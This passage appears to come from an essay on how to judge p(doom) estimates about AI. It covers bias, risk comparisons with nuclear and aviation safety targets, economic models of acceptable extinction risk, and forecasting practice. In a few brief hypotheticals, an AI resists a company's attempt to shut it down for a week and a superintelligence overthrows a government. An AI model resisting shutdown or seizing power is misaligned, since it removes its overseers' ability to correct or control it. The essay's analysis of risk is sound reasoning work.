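News coverage is another source of skewed evidence. People who overestimated how common homicide is had read a great deal about murders and little about diabetes, and they would have needed other sources to correct that impression. Journalists have an incentive to report frightening predictions about AI, while companies have an incentive to publicise its benefits. Evidence that coverage favours one side helps explain how people formed their views, but it doesn't show what they should believe.

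Trust may also matter. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, only 31% of people were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. The researchers link this to other findings that wealthier people trust institutions more. People whom institutions have often let down have some reason to doubt that those institutions will manage AI well. They may be generalising too far, but a critic would have to show this by discussing the institutions rather than by naming a bias.

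### When "you are biased" adds evidence

Alexander thinks it is fair to accuse someone of bias in public if the accusation gives them surprising information, quantifies the bias or points to a less biased source. Someone who cites the 70% from the Harvard talk may not know that the speaker helped run the survey, so telling them is useful. Recommending a survey of randomly chosen people instead also helps. It doesn't help to say "you have seen too many films", which they can't check, or "all the experts are biased", which leaves them no expert to consult.

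A well-supported accusation of bias should change an estimate by roughly the size of the bias. Suppose an experiment found that people who had watched a film about killer robots the night before gave a p(doom) twice as high as people who hadn't. A man who watched it last night and says 30% should consider something closer to 15%. He has no reason to drop to zero, because the experiment didn't test his other reasons. The accusation doesn't apply to someone who reached 30% without ever seeing the film.

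Yudkowsky advises critics to show what someone has got wrong about the facts before diagnosing the psychology behind the error. He warns that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". Learning about biases can also make people worse at changing their minds. In experiments by Taber and Lodge, students who knew more about politics were more prone to scrutinise unwelcome arguments harshly while accepting welcome ones.

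People are better placed to look for bias in themselves than in others. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, and later called that "complete gibberish". Alexander suspects that unpleasant encounters with communists biased him against communism, so he looks for good communist arguments to read.

Critics can check an accusation of bias by asking whether it would still hold if they were wrong about the size of the risk. "Your estimate doubled when I changed only the wording" would hold whether the danger was small or large. "You are only afraid because of films" would not, since people who were right to be afraid would have seen the same films. "You are only calm because nothing like this has happened before" would also fail, because people would be calm if there were little to fear.

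## Comparing AI risk with risks people accept elsewhere

People sometimes accuse each other of irrationality by comparing AI with other dangers. A worried person might tell a sceptic, "You would never board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing," and the sceptic might reply, "You fear AI but ignore nuclear war." Each accuses the other of treating similar risks differently without a good reason. Someone can make this mistake even if all their probabilities are coherent, because the accusation is partly about which risks they tolerate.

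### Making the comparison fair

A flight lasts a few hours, while a forecast for 2100 covers most of a century, so the plane comparison exaggerates. Five steps make such comparisons fairer:

1. Fix the harm. One death, a hundred deaths and the end of humanity need separate comparisons.
2. Turn both risks into yearly rates.
3. List what people gain by running each risk.
4. Ask who bears each risk and whether they agreed to it.
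5. Compare the two. If the person still treats them differently, ask for the reason, and whether they would accept the same reason in other cases.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median LEAP forecasts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 are 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. If the yearly risk r is constant, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is (1 − r)<sup>74</sup>. Setting this equal to 90% gives r = 1 − 0.9<sup>1/74</sup>, or about 0.14% a year (1 in 700). A 2% chance by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.03% a year (1 in 3,700).

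These are yearly chances that the catastrophe happens, and a person's own risk of dying in it also depends on how many people it kills. If it killed exactly a tenth of humanity, a randomly chosen person's risk would be 1 in 7,000 a year on the higher forecast and 1 in 37,000 on the lower. If it killed everyone, the risk would be 1 in 700 or 1 in 3,700.

The constant rate is a simplification. The LEAP medians for rapid progress imply about 0.25% a year until 2030, 0.21% from then until 2050 and 0.11% afterwards. An average can hide a dangerous period, a familiar problem in nuclear safety. In its 2026 draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells inspectors that operators shouldn't justify a period of heightened risk only by averaging it over a longer time. The annual rate also depends on the deadline. Amodei's upper figure of 25%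 comes to 0.4% a year if it covers the years to 2100, but 2.8% a year if it covers only the next ten.

### Targets for reactors, aircraft and dams

ONR divides risks into three bands. Above an upper limit, it considers a risk unacceptable. Below a much lower level, its inspectors don't press for improvements. In between, a risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

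American regulators have comparable figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history of its approach, includes a 1986 guideline for large releases of radioactive material. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a guideline for airliner equipment failures that would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft.

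| Harm | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of one member of the public (Britain, nuclear) | Upper limit 1 in 10,000 a year; lower level 1 in a million |
| Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people (Britain, nuclear) | Upper limit 1 in 100,000 a year; lower level 1 in 10 million |
| A large radioactive release from one reactor (US) | Less than 1 in a million per year of operation |
| Each catastrophic type of equipment failure on an airliner (US) | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less |

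At 0.14% a year, the forecast chance of a global catastrophe from AI is about 140 times the British upper limit for accidents that kill 100 people, and 1,400 times the American guideline for a large release. If an airliner had 100 possible catastrophic failures that each just met the aviation guideline, a passenger who stayed in the air all year would have about a 0.09% chance of experiencing one.

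But a target for one plant is not directly comparable to a risk to everyone. If the world had 400 reactors that each just met the American guideline, the chance of a large release somewhere would be 1 in 2,500 a year, or about 3% by 2100. That is higher than the 2% forecast for an AI catastrophe, although even a very bad reactor accident would kill far fewer people. The AI forecasts already cover the danger from every system in the world. If 100 AI systems contributed equally to the 0.14% annual risk, each would account for about 1 in 70,000 a year. That is slightly above the British limit for one nuclear site, but the harm would be millions of times greater.

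Comparing the risk to one person avoids the problem of counting plants. On the higher forecast, a catastrophe that killed exactly a tenth of humanity would put each person's risk at 1 in 7,000 a year, just above the British limit of 1 in 10,000. On the lower forecast, the risk would be 1 in 37,000, which is within the tolerable band. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the risk would be about 14 times the limit on the higher forecast and about 3 times the limit on the lower one. A critic who says that AI breaks nuclear safety standards therefore has to say which forecast and what death toll they are assuming.

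The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, uses another measure of risk. It multiplies the yearly probability of each way a dam could fail by the deaths that failure would cause, and adds up the results. By this measure, a 0.14% yearly chance of 800 million deaths comes to about 1.1 million expected deaths a year. But the bureau doesn't base its decisions only on such numbers. Its engineers can leave a dam alone when its estimated risk is above the guideline, or recommend work when the risk is below it, if they make a good written case. They would normally rule out rebuilding an entire spillway just to reduce the chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million.

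Some people want similar limits for AI. In 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a very powerful system before releasing it, as physicists calculated before the first nuclear test whether it could ignite the atmosphere. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies should state how much risk is too much, but that risk estimates are too unreliable for companies to base release decisions directly on them. They suggest using the stated limits to choose which dangerous capabilities should stop a release, since companies can test for those.

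Regulators have also been wary of relying on risk estimates, even ones much better than those for AI. In 1990 the NRC concluded that its risk estimates were still too uncertain for its numerical goals to serve as licensing standards. The FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. This uncertainty is a good reason not to license AI systems by p(doom). It doesn't excuse a developer from showing that a system is safe, because both regulators also require evidence about the design.

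### Why people can reasonably tolerate different risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. He measured what people put up with, which may differ from what they would accept if they knew the risks or had better options. Still, most people distinguish between endangering yourself and endangering a stranger. ONR's upper limit for workers, who are paid and trained, is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public.

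People choose to ski, but nobody can opt out of a global AI catastrophe, which is a reason to demand more safety from AI than from skiing. It isn't a reason to demand more safety from AI than from nuclear weapons, because most victims of a nuclear war wouldn't have chosen it either.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that two qualities explained much of the variation in how people rate hazards. One was dread, which people feel most about hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. The other was unfamiliarity, which is greatest for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated, while experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths more closely. Someone who fears AI more than car accidents may therefore agree with an expert about the number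 of deaths but also care about other features of the risk.

Some of those things are good reasons for caution. Separate accidents leave survivors who can recover, even if they kill as many people in total as a disaster that leaves nobody alive. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, with a coefficient of 1.2. If that is an exponent on the number of early deaths, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as about 250 separate deaths. The two numerical health goals that the commission adopted in 1986 include no such weight. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to add one even if they agree on every probability.

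Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason, since a new technology may be safer than an old one, but it matters when it reflects poor evidence. Airlines have records of millions of flights, while superintelligent AI has no track record. ONR expects a more rigorous safety case when the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. A sceptic can answer that an unreliable forecast of danger is a poor reason to give up large benefits. Both positions are reasonable, as long as the sceptic doesn't demand better evidence of danger than of benefits.

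Benefits are the most obvious reason to tolerate a risk. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, British guidance on tolerable nuclear risk, first published in 1988, compares nuclear risk with other risks that society bears in return for benefits. A person who expects AI to cure cancer can consistently accept more danger from it than someone who expects only better chatbots. The two disagree about what AI will do, and evidence could show which is right. Two people who expect the same cures could still disagree about how much danger the cures are worth, which is a difference in values.

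### Jones's price for extinction risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk a society might accept in exchange for growth. His model society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year the AI runs, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. The society should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a person's yearly consumption, a threshold found by dividing the growth rate by the yearly risk (10% ÷ 1%). In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption, so the society should start running the AI.

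As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. They should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the threshold falls from ten years of consumption to five, and they shouldn't start.

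In a second model, the whole risk arrives at once when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
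| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% annual death rate discounts it by another 1%, so, ignoring growth, a life is worth roughly 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 good years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A gamble that replaces 50 years with 67 is worth taking if the chance of losing everything is below 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

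Jones doesn't present these cutoffs as answers to whether society should build AI. The models leave out the options of waiting and of making AI safer first. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would consider the chance of extinction worse. That assumption makes the cutoffs too high for anyone who values humanity's survival in addition to individual lives.

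Growiec and Prettner get much lower cutoffs from a similar model. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Their results differ from Jones's mostly because they value life differently. Jones sets a year of life at six times yearly consumption whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner's results imply about 11 times when γ is 1, 430 times when it is 1.5 and 47,000 times when it is 2. Nobody who takes a dangerous job for better pay values life at 47,000 times consumption, so the lowest cutoffs don't describe how people treat risks to themselves. They could still suit someone who thinks humanity should be much more careful about extinction than individuals are about their own deaths.

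These models can be used to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent with the risk they accept. Someone who accepts a 20% risk for economic growth alone must have a γ close to 1. Someone with a γ of 2 or 3 who accepts the same risk must expect much longer lives. Polls about whether people are concerned don't measure any of this. To find out what risk the public would accept, a pollster would have to offer a specific risk together with specific benefits.

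Jones also considers spending on AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the US produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of output a year on AI safety is worthwhile, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

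A person who supported the Covid restrictions, puts the risk from AI at 1% and opposes any spending on AI safety should explain why they treat the two risks differently. They might say that nobody knows how to spend the money in a way that reduces the risk. That would be a good answer, since Jones finds that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it.

### Developers who build what they fear

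Developers who say AI has a substantial chance of causing catastrophe and keep building it are the most obvious people to accuse of inconsistency. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones says that developers such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledge that AI could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe and Musk's of about 20% are far above any risk that a nuclear regulator would tolerate. Their decision to keep building AI is poor evidence of whether they believe these estimates, but a critic can still ask whether the decision is consistent with them.

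The benefits might justify the risk. If AI would halve the death rate, Jones's cutoffs for acceptable risk, 26.5% and 29%, are higher than Amodei's whole range. But the developer would also have to show that going ahead now is better than waiting. Suppose ten years of safety research would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%. Halving a 1% annual death rate ten years earlier would save about 5% of the population, but waiting would lower everyone's chance of dying in the catastrophe by 15 percentage points. Waiting would be better unless the lost growth was worth more than the difference.

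Developers usually answer that waiting isn't an option because rivals would build the technology anyway. A company that can't stop its rivals should therefore compare the risk if it builds with the risk if it drops out. If the chance of doom is 20% without the company and 18% with it because of its safety research, building makes people safer. If the company's presence also speeds up the race and adds three percentage points, the chance rises to 21% and the argument fails. A developer who relies on this argument should be able to say roughly how large each effect is, and what would persuade them that the company was making things worse.

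Every AI company can argue that its rivals would build the technology even if it stopped. Suppose each of five companies correctly believes that the risk will stay at 20% if it alone stops, but would fall to 2% if all five did. Each then has a strong reason to support an enforceable rule that binds them all. A company that cites its rivals as its reason for building but opposes such a rule needs a different reason for opposing it, because the rule would stop its rivals too. It might think that the rule would be unenforceable, or that it would hand control to a reckless government.

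Even a developer who passes these tests is still risking other people's lives. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take such risks. Jones's model suggests that wealth should make them more cautious, because rich people gain less from extra consumption than poor people do and would lose lives they value highly. The public's complaint that nobody asked them would remain even if the developers' beliefs and values were fully consistent.

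### Worried people who neglect other dangers

The charge of ignoring nuclear war is weak against the public. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which people in Britain named the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. Only 9% mentioned AI, while 42% mentioned nuclear weapons and 58% mentioned climate change. The charge is more plausible against people who spend their time and money on AI alone.

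People's own forecasts can show how much they neglect other risks when they focus on AI. In the LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes from any cause that would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. So someone who expects slow progress and accepts the 30% figure, but calls AI the only serious threat, is ignoring most of the risk they believe exists.

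Engineered pandemics are a useful comparison because many of the same forecasters estimated their risk. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses the XPT's forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the danger that someone will design a deadly virus. The median domain expert gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with LEAP's, which use a threshold ten times higher. But someone who cites the XPT's experts on AI and dismisses its experts on pandemics should explain why they trust only one group.

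Clancy finds that whether faster science does more harm than good can depend on whether one uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. By his estimate, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that faster science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. He leans towards the superforecasters. A sceptic who relies on superforecasters to dismiss AI risk should also accept their lower figures for pandemics, even if that weakens the case for a biosecurity programme the sceptic supports.

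A worried person can still have good reasons to concentrate on AI. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and nuclear war has a 10% chance. If a donation would remove a thousandth of the AI risk but only a ten-thousandth of the nuclear risk, perhaps because fewer people are working on AI, it does five times as much good when spent on AI. People also specialise, and a heart surgeon isn't wrong to leave cancer to other doctors. But these reasons only explain how someone spends their own money or time, and don't justify telling a government to ignore nuclear war or supporting an AI policy without asking whether it would make war more likely.

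### What an inconsistency proves

A person who treats two risks differently is being inconsistent if they can't name a relevant difference between them, or if they name one that they ignore elsewhere. Suppose an official refuses to license a reactor because it has a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people, but approves an AI system that they estimate has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing everyone. If the official cites AI's economic benefits, a critic can ask whether they gave the reactor's electricity the same consideration. If the official says the AI estimate is only a guess, the critic can ask what estimate they used when they approved the system.

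Suppose an official refuses to license a reactor but allows an AI system they consider at least as risky. If they can't justify the difference, they have contradicted themselves, but either decision could be the wrong one. They could block the AI system, license the reactor or conclude that their estimate of the AI risk was too high. Someone who thinks that excessive caution about nuclear power has kept coal plants open would reconsider the reactor first. A worried campaigner who accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of nuclear war, but wants to ban AI at 1 in 10,000, could likewise demand more action against nuclear war or tolerate more risk from AI. To decide, they need evidence about the dangers and a view of what the benefits are worth.

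## Judging the reasoning before the outcome is known

One official may weigh the dangers of an AI system carefully before approving it and still be unlucky, while another may barely consider them and have nothing go wrong. People find it hard to tell the two apart even after the outcome is known. With AI doom, they have to judge one another's reasoning before there is any outcome.

### The same decision with two endings

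In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to 20 students and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each one from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students' average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

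The students had all the information the doctor had, so the death gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Marking a decision down for its result in such a case is called outcome bias. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that the outcome shouldn't count, but their ratings showed the bias anyway. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, also found that outcomes affect how people judge decisions.

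Some students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his choice higher if they learned that the bet would have lost.

In the last experiment, students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards. The student and the classmate would each win $20 if the next card was red. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back and switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. The classmate who lost both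 draws had therefore reasoned better than the one who won both. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Outcomes are fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If an AI system causes a disaster and the developer has kept its test results secret, the public can reasonably suspect that the tests looked bad. That suspicion should fade if the developer publishes the results and they look good.

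### Disasters that didn't happen

People still argue about whether the warnings that computers would fail in January 2000 because of how they stored dates were a false alarm, or whether programmers prevented a disaster. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on fixes, and little went wrong. Critics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few serious problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that software companies made elsewhere.

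The critics are right to look at unprepared countries. Suppose that, if the danger was real, a well-prepared country had a 95% chance of avoiding serious trouble and an unprepared country had a 40% chance. A quiet January then has a Bayes factor in favour of a false alarm of only about 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95) in the well-prepared country, compared with 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4) in the unprepared one. The defenders' reply matters because it would raise that 40%, which would weaken the evidence for a false alarm. The faults that programmers found and fixed are also useful evidence, since someone can work out what each would have done.

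The same dispute could arise over AI. If governments impose strict safeguards and nothing terrible happens by 2050, worried people will credit the safeguards and sceptics will say there was never any danger. Worried people can't just assume the safeguards worked, because anyone could say the same of a useless precaution. Both sides would have more evidence if testers recorded the dangerous faults they found before release and researchers compared places with strong and weak safeguards.

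Extinction creates a different problem, because forecasts of it can be scored only if it doesn't happen. If humanity is alive in 2100, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is worse than the 0.000001 for someone who said 0.1%. If humanity had died out, the first person would have had the better score, 0.81 against 0.998, but nobody would be left to calculate it. A forecaster who cares about their published score therefore does best by saying 0%, whatever they believe.

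### What survival proves

Each year without a catastrophe is evidence for low estimates of the risk, but usually very weak evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both think the yearly risk is constant over the 74 years from 2026. The first person should then expect to get through nine years without a catastrophe with probability 0.9<sup>9/74</sup>, or 98.7%, and the second with probability 0.999<sup>9/74</sup>, or 99.99%. The ratio of these probabilities, called the Bayes factor, is about 1.01. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would end up 50.3% confident in the lower one. Even if there were no catastrophe by 2100, the Bayes factor would be only 0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11.

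Nine quiet years count for much more against a person who expects doom soon:

| Forecast of doom | Probability it gave to nine quiet years | Bayes factor in favour of the person who said 0.1% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2100 | 98.7% | 1.01 |
| 90% by 2100 | 76% | 1.3 |
| 10% within ten years | 91% | 1.1 |
| 50% within nine years | 50% | 2 |
| 90% within nine years | 10% | 10 |
| 99% within nine years | 1% | 100 |

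This depends on the rate being constant. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s and sees almost no chance of doom before then predicted the quiet years as confidently as any sceptic, so those years aren't evidence against their view. Nine quiet years after such AI arrived would be strong evidence against it.

Some recent forecasts can be tested soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If a year passes with no slowdown and no such AI, that is a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of someone who thought it impossible. That one year would count for more against Christiano's forecast than 74 years would against the person who said 10% by 2100.

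*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, includes a similar test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gives it about 20%. If it doesn't happen, the Bayes factor in Erdil's favour will be at least 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. If it does, the factor in Kokotajlo's favour will be at least 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5.

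A miss on either forecast would count mainly against the forecaster's dates. In *Where I stand on RSI*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. These misses count most against people who gave early dates and high probabilities.

### Six things to check

Since survival says so little about most estimates of p(doom), a critic has to look at the reasoning. Six things can be checked today:

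1. The estimate names an event and a date.
2. The person says what evidence the estimate rests on.
3. They have compared AI with more than one set of past cases, including one that doesn't suit them.
4. They describe the strongest opposing argument in terms its supporters would accept.
5. They have said in advance which observations would change the estimate, and by roughly how much.
6. When those observations arrive, they revise it.

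Much of the evidence that such habits are associated with accuracy comes from a forecasting competition about world politics that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored in the 2010s. Tetlock and colleagues, who ran one of the five competing teams, analyzed three years of data. The habits that best predicted accuracy were updating forecasts more often, linking to more sources in written reasons, opening more news stories and writing more detailed comments. Answering more questions did not predict accuracy. These findings support stating evidence and revising forecasts, although conscientious people may have these habits and also forecast well without one causing the other.

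Some of the support for comparing past cases comes from experiments. The team trained some forecasters to look for similar cases and work out base rates, and in the early years the training improved accuracy. Because the training also covered other skills, nobody can say how much of the gain came from the base rates. In the fourth year, among the groups the team judged on accuracy, trained and untrained forecasters did about equally well. Karvetski and colleagues later analysed forecasters' written reasons and found that the best forecasters mentioned more comparison cases and weighed conflicting views more.

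That second finding also supports describing opposing arguments fairly, as do laboratory experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to an audience whose opinions they didn't know. Having to justify themselves moderately reduced some biases, perhaps because it made people think about what a critic might say.

Naming observations in advance helps because people can't reliably reconstruct what they would have expected. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who had been told how a story ended estimated how likely they would have thought that ending if they hadn't known it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who hadn't been told. A sceptic who sees an AI accident in 2030 may sincerely feel that he always expected such accidents, and a note from 2026 would show whether he did.

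A forecast has to name an event and a date before anyone can check the other items, though naming them doesn't make the forecast more accurate. The competition used only questions of this kind, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. Those questions were also settled within months, so none of this evidence shows directly that the six habits improve estimates of extinction risk.

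### What happened when researchers graded procedure

Rewarding people for good procedure can lead them to follow it as a ritual. Tetlock and colleagues tested this in the competition's fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015, with 1,850 volunteers and 137 questions. They gave everyone the same 90-minute training, then randomly assigned people to be judged on accuracy, on procedure, or equally on both. Half of the procedure score was based on the habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years. The other half was based on ratings by forecasters outside the experiment, who assessed how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the training.

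| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Procedure | 0.33 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the usual scale, and lower is better. The group judged on procedure did worst, even though its members had the most reason to follow the guidelines. The gap was small for individual forecasters and appeared only on later questions, which suggests that people judged on accuracy learned more as they went along. Individuals judged on both procedure and accuracy did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

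A habit that correlates with accuracy may stop doing so once people earn points for it. For example, someone who earns points for links can add them without reading more. Anyone grading arguments about AI should therefore check whether the evidence supports the estimate rather than count the sources.

People judged on procedure wrote comments that changed more minds than the other groups' comments did, but each change of mind improved the reader's accuracy by about the same amount, whichever group's comment prompted it. Readers therefore can't assume that a more persuasive essay about AI is more accurate.

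The experiment doesn't show that critics should ignore procedure and wait for results. Its forecasters got clear feedback on more than a hundred questions in ten months, and nobody will get such feedback on forecasts of extinction. The relevant comparison there would be between grading procedure and grading nothing. Forecasters who weren't held accountable for anything had the worst score, 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them separately and hadn't trained them, so their result is only weak evidence that grading procedure is better.

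### Two short arguments, graded

Jana, who is worried about AI, writes: "There is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050. AI already leads about a quarter of the research at one top company, up from almost nothing in February. When humans reached new continents, most of the large animals died out. Sceptics can't imagine anything they haven't seen before. If AI turns out to be easier to control than I expect, I'll think again."

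Karl writes: "AI won't wipe us out. People have feared new machines for centuries, and none has wiped us out. The best argument against me is that AI could speed up its own development until nobody can check what it is doing. But customers won't pay for systems that don't obey them, so companies will solve that problem first. If a company tried to shut down one of its systems and failed for a week, I'd put the risk by 2100 at 5%."

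| | Jana | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Event and date | Clear | No date or number for his present view |
| Evidence | A checkable fact about research, but nothing about control | A claim about customers, with no support |
| Past cases | One set, which suits her | One set, which suits him |
| Opposing argument | An insult | Fair, with an answer |
| Observations named in advance | Too vague to check | Clear, with a size |
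| Revision | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Adding up the marks to declare a winner would be a mistake. Jana's argument is poor even if her figure is about right, because it gives no reason to expect that people will lose control. Karl's omission of a number is more serious than it looks, because readers need one to check whether his beliefs are coherent. If he now puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, coherence allows him at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 5%, so he must think a week-long failure to shut down an AI is very unlikely.

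Both could improve their arguments in a few sentences. Jana could say what kind of control she expects to fail and which test result would lower her estimate to 10%. Karl could give a number and some examples of companies fixing dangerous products before selling them, then look for companies that didn't. A critic who asks for these details and gets no answer has a much better complaint than one who dislikes Jana's 30% or Karl's "won't".

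### A public change of mind

In November 2026 Patel announced that he had changed his mind about how soon AI will surpass people. He had left a detailed record of his earlier views. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) said he would accept an even bet on 2028 for AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, and on 2032 for AI that could learn on the job as well as a person. He thought the inability to learn this way was a huge obstacle. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he replied to people who expected automated AI researchers to remove the obstacle. He found it "super implausible" that AI without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI.

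Eleven months later, Patel (2026) accepted much of the argument he had rejected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The event and date are fairly clear, but his probability is less clear than in 2025, when he gave explicit even odds.

Patel states his evidence in a form that others can check. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic has an interest in that result, which makes METR's assessment more valuable. Patel was also struck by how quickly AI had gone from failing at school mathematics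 to solving a Millennium Prize problem.

The best part of the revision is how he treats opponents. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions. He replies that AI research depends less on such questions than mathematics does, because companies mainly want to know which methods work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers critics by name and grants that AI is still worse than people at almost everything.

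He does less well at saying in advance what would change his mind. Progress in mathematics and AI research changed it, although the obstacle he described in 2025 remained. AI still couldn't do his video editor's job, which was his example of learning at work. He now argues that AI can improve AI research without learning like an employee, because researchers can measure success, for instance by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This answers his objection of December 2025. But neither of his 2025 bets was about mathematics, so readers can't check his reaction against an earlier commitment.

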